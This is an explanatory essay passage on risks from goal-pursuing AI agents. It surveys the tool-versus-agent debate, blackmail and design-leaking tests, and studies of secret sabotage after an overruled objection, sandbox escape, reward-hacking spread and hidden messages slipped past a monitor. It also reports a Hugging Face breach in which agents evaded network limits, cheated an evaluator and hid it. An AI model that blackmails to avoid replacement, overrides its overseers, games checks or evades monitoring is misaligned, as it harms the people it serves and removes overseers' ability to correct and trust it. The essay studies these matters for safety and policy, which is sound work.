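They want to use the Scientist AI to help human scientists, to support research on safer advanced AI, and to check agents' actions. As a check, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and software would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. For example, if the limit were 0.1% and the estimated risk from deleting a folder were 3%, the software would block the deletion.

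Over a long task, though, small risks add up. If each of 1,000 actions carries an independent 0.1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. The check would therefore have to assess whole plans or use a much lower limit for each action. More fundamentally, the paper is a research plan, and its safety guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit. With the computing power developers have, the probabilities would be approximate and might be least accurate for the unusual actions that matter most.

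The paper also concedes that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, doing what it suggests and reporting what happened. It proposes adding technical guardrails, security and law to guard against this. Removing goals from the model would therefore prevent accidents better than it would prevent misuse.

### The tool AI debate

People were arguing about this more than a decade before companies sold agents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. A highly advanced "tool AI" could likewise calculate which action best achieved some aim, explain the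 result and the alternatives, and leave the decision to a person.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that Google Maps is safe because drivers want something simple, a short journey, and can easily judge the route. A plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy might have thousands of steps whose consequences no person could check. The system would have to decide which consequences to show, which would require a good model of what people care about. Designing such a model is much of the problem that Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Approving such a plan would be like the mailbox owner approving two thousand deletions at once, except that even a careful owner couldn't judge the plan.

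In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tool AIs would not remain tools even if they were safer than agents. A system that has to wait for a person is slower and costs more to run, so it loses out economically to one that acts on its own. He also argued that agents can become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments, data and calculations learns more than one that receives them passively.

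Developers have since turned chatbots into agents, which supports the economic argument. They used essentially the loop that Bengio and colleagues warn about, in which software carries out the model's suggestion and returns the result. But Karnofsky could still be right that tools are safer. Gwern's argument shows that safer systems will lose in an open market, which is as much a reason to regulate as to give up on tools.

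### MIRI's view: the danger comes with the ability

Researchers at MIRI accept that goal-pursuing AI is dangerous, but they don't think the danger begins when a chatbot gets tools. Nate Soares argued in a 2023 essay that an AI's ability to solve long problems is nearly the same thing as its tendency to "want" things, using "want" only to describe behaviour. A long problem has obstacles that nobody can list in advance, so a system that solves it must notice when its approach is failing and find another way to the same result, which looks from the outside like wanting that result.

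Soares and Yudkowsky developed this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training a system to succeed produces this persistence but doesn't let developers control what the system pursues. They want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, whether companies sell it as a chatbot or an agent.

On this view, today's chatbots are harmless because they are not yet capable enough, so their record offers little reassurance about more capable ones. A chatbot that could design a new medicine would have to keep working toward that result through years' worth of scientific obstacles. It would still do this without email access, and it could still influence the people who read its answers. In this account, whether a system is a chatbot or an agent matters much less than the difficulty of the problems it can solve.

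Part of this prediction can now be tested on existing models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes that physicists had abandoned as too laborious. This kind of persistence has clearly come with longer time horizons, and the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that models sometimes persist in pursuing the wrong thing. However, persisting until a calculation is finished doesn't show that a system has any aim afterwards, and the argument that it would resist shutdown depends on its having one.

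### LeCun's view: build the objectives in

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he proposed agents that predict the results of their actions and choose the plan with the lowest "cost". Designers would hard-wire part of the cost so that the agent could not learn to ignore it. LeCun has since called this approach objective-driven AI, in which some of the objectives are guardrails. A mailbox agent of this type would reject any plan it predicted would delete a hospital letter, even if the plan made the inbox much tidier.

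LeCun considers current chatbots harder to control because they produce text word by word, with no explicit objective that a designer can inspect. He also doesn't think intelligence brings a desire for power. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, and that machines won't have it unless people build it in.

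In a public exchange that year, Russell answered that a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has no drive to dominate. LeCun replied that designers could add terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour. Russell worried that they would be fixing loopholes one at a time while the system got better at finding new ones.

How to write those terms is an unsolved problem. Bengio and colleagues compare it to drafting a law with no loopholes, and think it may be impossible to define morally wrong behaviour without listing every case. It is easy to write a term for "never delete a message from this address" but hard to write one for "never mislead the owner". A hard-wired cost also depends on the agent's learned predictions, so the guardrail doesn't apply if the agent mistakes the hospital letter for advertising. LeCun's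 design is most convincing for agents with narrow jobs and concrete prohibitions, but ordinary permissions can often enforce those prohibitions too.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The arguments so far concern what capable systems would do, while Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested what existing models do when their goals conflict with their employer's. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email agent at a fictional company, with access to all its messages and permission to send emails without approval. In one version, the emails the agent read showed that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In another, someone claiming to represent a competitor asked for confidential military designs.

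The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether it had a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. The table shows results for seven of the models, each from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking designs: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
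| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

With neither factor present, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked the designs in one run. Direct instructions not to misbehave reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and its leaking rate from 96% to 75% when both factors were present. This supports the conclusion drawn earlier from the case of Yue's mailbox, that a typed instruction is a weak safeguard.

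The set-up was artificial. The researchers closed off honest alternatives, for instance by implying that other executives were unreachable, and repeatedly adjusted the scenarios until two Claude models misbehaved more. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone at a real company. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

The results also only partly fit the four-step argument. In the "replacement only" version, the new model had the same goals as the old one, so accepting replacement should have served those goals at least as well. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero, as this reasoning predicts, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs. Some models distrusted the description of their replacement, and others asserted that self-preservation mattered. They may have been imitating how people or fictional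 machines react to such threats. That would be a different cause from long-term planning, and different training might correct it.

Another result supports Cohen and colleagues' concern about tests. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the gap doesn't prove that recognising a test made the model blackmail less. But the gap is large, and in the direction that would make tests understate the risk.

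### Results from 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes part of that work. Researchers were also finding other problems. Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and the team had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one run, and the other ten models never did.

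Many models interfered openly instead. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team in 13 of 20 runs, while Opus 4.7 did so in two. Open interference is easier to correct, but the agent has still overridden the people in charge. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by looking for failures in particular models. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave up to about 16% of the time.

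In another simulation, a GPT-5.5 agent discovered that its user was misleading investors, and warned the investors after the user had told it to stop acting. Many people would approve of the motive, but the user had still failed to stop the agent, even though the agent's survival was not at stake. Outside the laboratory, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a charting library, apparently to pressure him into accepting it. A chatbot could have written the same attack, but a person would have had to decide to publish it.

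The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and with the model's usual safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to cause harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

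These models overstepped their limits to finish a narrow exercise, and nothing in the incidents indicates that they were planning for anything after it. The danger is therefore more immediate than the four-step argument implies, because an agent can do damage without long-term goals, but the behaviour is also easier to observe and train against.

Newer Claude models behave much better in some tests. In a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit an agent's access) that Anthropic deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios. Pogorelec gives rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases designed to tempt them, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier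 models. Simple deployment measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often the models reached outside by up to 96%. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 but behaved better here, whereas a simple reading of the four steps would predict worse behaviour.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the models are also more aware of tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audits were separate from the sandbox tests, and Anthropic's system card gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better recognition of tests, but the published rates can't show how much.

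## Groups of agents, the 2026 Hugging Face breach, and who is answerable

The audits and sandbox tests above examined one agent at a time, but agents often work in teams or encounter other people's agents in a shared calendar, market or code library. A group can cause harm even if each member would behave well alone.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal still get in each other's way. The researchers trained one model on American driving conventions, where drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull to the left. Each rule works in its own country, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,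 while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant does what its owner wants, but if many people had one, nobody could get a table. In an earlier set of tests, language models managed a shared fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. The best models avoided a collapse in only 54% of runs.

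Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. After German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, so this hazard is not new. Language models may add to it by communicating covertly. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past a monitoring model 26% of the time.

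They expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing the goals that cause them. Aligning each agent with its user would not stop agents from competing for a limited number of restaurant tables. By the remedy test, conflict between agents is therefore a different problem from misbehaviour by a single agent.

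### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Three studies from late 2026 measured what changes when agents work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so they could pass only by cheating. They were told not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid compared agents that saw a teammate's cheat with agents that worked alone or saw an empty record of the team's work.

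Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat.

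Much of this effect can occur with a single agent. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. An agent working alone could find an approved cheat in its own files and copy it too. A group makes this more likely because its members keep producing examples for one another. The results also vary by model. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

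### Safety as someone else's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a team of nine agents (a project manager and eight programmers) with a single agent running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both requirements was impossible because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and treating just 27 of them at $4,000 each would bring the average to $1,080.

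Teams gave more weight to cost than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agents' software did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

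Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. It explained less of the gap in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to weigh limiting misinformation against gaining page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of its individual members or from how the same team behaved on another task.

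Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any agent's code. Human organisations have long used the same remedy, but a lone chatbot does not need it.

### One agent each or one for everyone

The agents in a Srinivasan team all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, which was a single agent serving every user, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table shows results from three of the settings for teams whose agents could exchange messages, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

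| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. The assistants often placed an order before reading the other agents' messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes with software that blocked the order until the agent had read those messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran them without it.

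In the computing-budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 agents to 16. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. The runs in which this happened usually scored higher, so a good result for the group can hide bad treatment of some of its members.

Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. Firmer instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95.3%, well above their coordinator's score. Using a coordinator is often unrealistic, since rival companies would rarely trust their business to the same agent. People who book for themselves also overlook messages and grab shared resources, and Paliskara and colleagues did not test groups of people. Their results show that separate agents need rules for sharing, but they don't show that agents share less well than the people they replace.

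### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training agents and testing their cybersecurity skills, a large group of them did damage outside an experiment. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how the agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Without a human directing the individual steps, they also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

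OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the breach. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. This resembles the influence between teammates that Vaid measured.

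The break-in also gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the answer they were looking for but wrongly believed that the grading software would require more.

### Misaligned agents or a careless company

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the breach mainly as evidence about agents. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In February, the *International AI Safety Report* had judged that current systems did not meet the capability condition.

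The two bodies define loss of control differently. The breach does not meet the February report's stricter definition, because OpenAI did stop the agents. The UN panel defines it more broadly as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which fairly describes the weeks when OpenAI's restrictions were failing. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, which might understand their safeguards and plan around them.

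Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, deny that the failure was unique to agents. They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. In their account, the company set a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts followed logically. They also object to reading motives into the agents' written reasoning, which in their view only reflects what text is plausible given the training data and the context.

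*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with a list of missed warnings. OpenAI staff saw an agent gain forbidden internet access on 26 May. They let the tests continue after an alert on 27 June, and restarted them on 7 July after another. On 29 July, 64 days after the first sign, the company found a last copy of a model still running. OpenAI replies that the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. That explains the delay, but it is also an organisational failure.

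Tucker and colleagues agree with the panel about the cause more than their criticism suggests. A fixed goal that leads to harmful shortcuts is a standard example of misalignment, so the dispute is largely about responsibility. Their claim that agents made no difference is harder to accept, because if OpenAI had tested a chatbot just as carelessly, it could have described a break-in but not carried one out.

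In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the breach. They also agree with AI safety researchers that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They think additional effort is better spent on control (restricting and monitoring what agents can do) than on alignment. They also want standards for how companies organise their safety work, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

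The essay revises their 2025 *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and rejected treating it as a separate species. They now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas like cybersecurity. They still believe that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it becomes catastrophic, and they count the breach as support because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. The missed warnings weaken that reassurance, since visible behaviour only helps if someone acts on it.

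The breach can't settle which cause matters more, because removing either would have prevented it. Well-behaved agents would have stayed inside a leaky test environment, and a secure environment would have contained badly behaved ones. But each reading leads to a different remedy:

- If training gives agents goals of their own, stronger barriers only buy time, and developers need to change how they train agents before making them more capable.
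- If the barriers were too weak, developers should spend first on isolation, monitoring and restricted access.
- If managers ignored warnings, regulators and courts should impose costs on the company, whatever the agents' goals were.

OpenAI's response covers the first two. In 2023 its researchers described agents mainly as a multiplier of AI's existing effects, but the company now calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It promises stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and more computing power for monitoring models' reasoning. It also says it will pace capabilities when its safeguards require it. OpenAI can change these commitments by itself, so its critics also want outside enforcement.

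### What existing law covers

Companies already answer for some of what their software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that a bereavement discount was available after the trip, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages. The decision comes from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that issued the wrong ticket.

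Contract law recognized agreements made by software long before language models existed. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. The user whose agent bought a plane ticket to Japan while looking for a cheesecake recipe would therefore probably owe the airline the fare. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, but not mistakes made by their own software.

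A third party such as Hugging Face would more likely sue for negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its losses. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute the cause or say they could not have foreseen the harm, although a record of earlier warnings would make the second argument difficult. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which a hack often causes.

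Criminal law has a different gap. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. To get around such problems, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care.

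In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the law of agency can apply unchanged to software. An employer can influence a human agent with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret. He wants new technical and legal measures that make AI agents' activities visible and assign liability for the harm they do. Hammond and colleagues call the rules on agents' contractual obligations and accountability "underdeveloped".

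Responsibility is hardest to assign when agents have different owners. OpenAI ran all the agents in the breach, so a court could hold the company liable without working out which agent did what. In a clinic like the one Paliskara and colleagues simulated, dozens of agents act for different patients. If an urgent patient misses treatment because those agents together filled the calendar, each owner can say that their own agent acted reasonably.

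### Whether governments treat agents as a separate category

Singapore does so most explicitly. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit what agents can reach, keep people accountable for them, add technical controls and tell users what they are responsible for. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international research agenda, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

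The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop voluntary standards for secure agents that can work together. So far, the initiative has not created any legal duties specific to agents.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", and its rules depend mostly on what people use the system for and how capable the underlying model is. The act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the Hugging Face breach happened during that stage. Developers of the most capable models still have some duties during training.

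A revised EU directive extends product liability to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and they won't have to prove negligence. The owner of a personal mailbox might therefore recover the cost of messages that a defective agent destroyed, but a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

The American inquiries into the breach don't depend on a special category either. Nguyen and colleagues list investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They urge investigators to start with the decisions OpenAI's managers made, because an inquiry into why the agents misbehaved could supply the company's defence.
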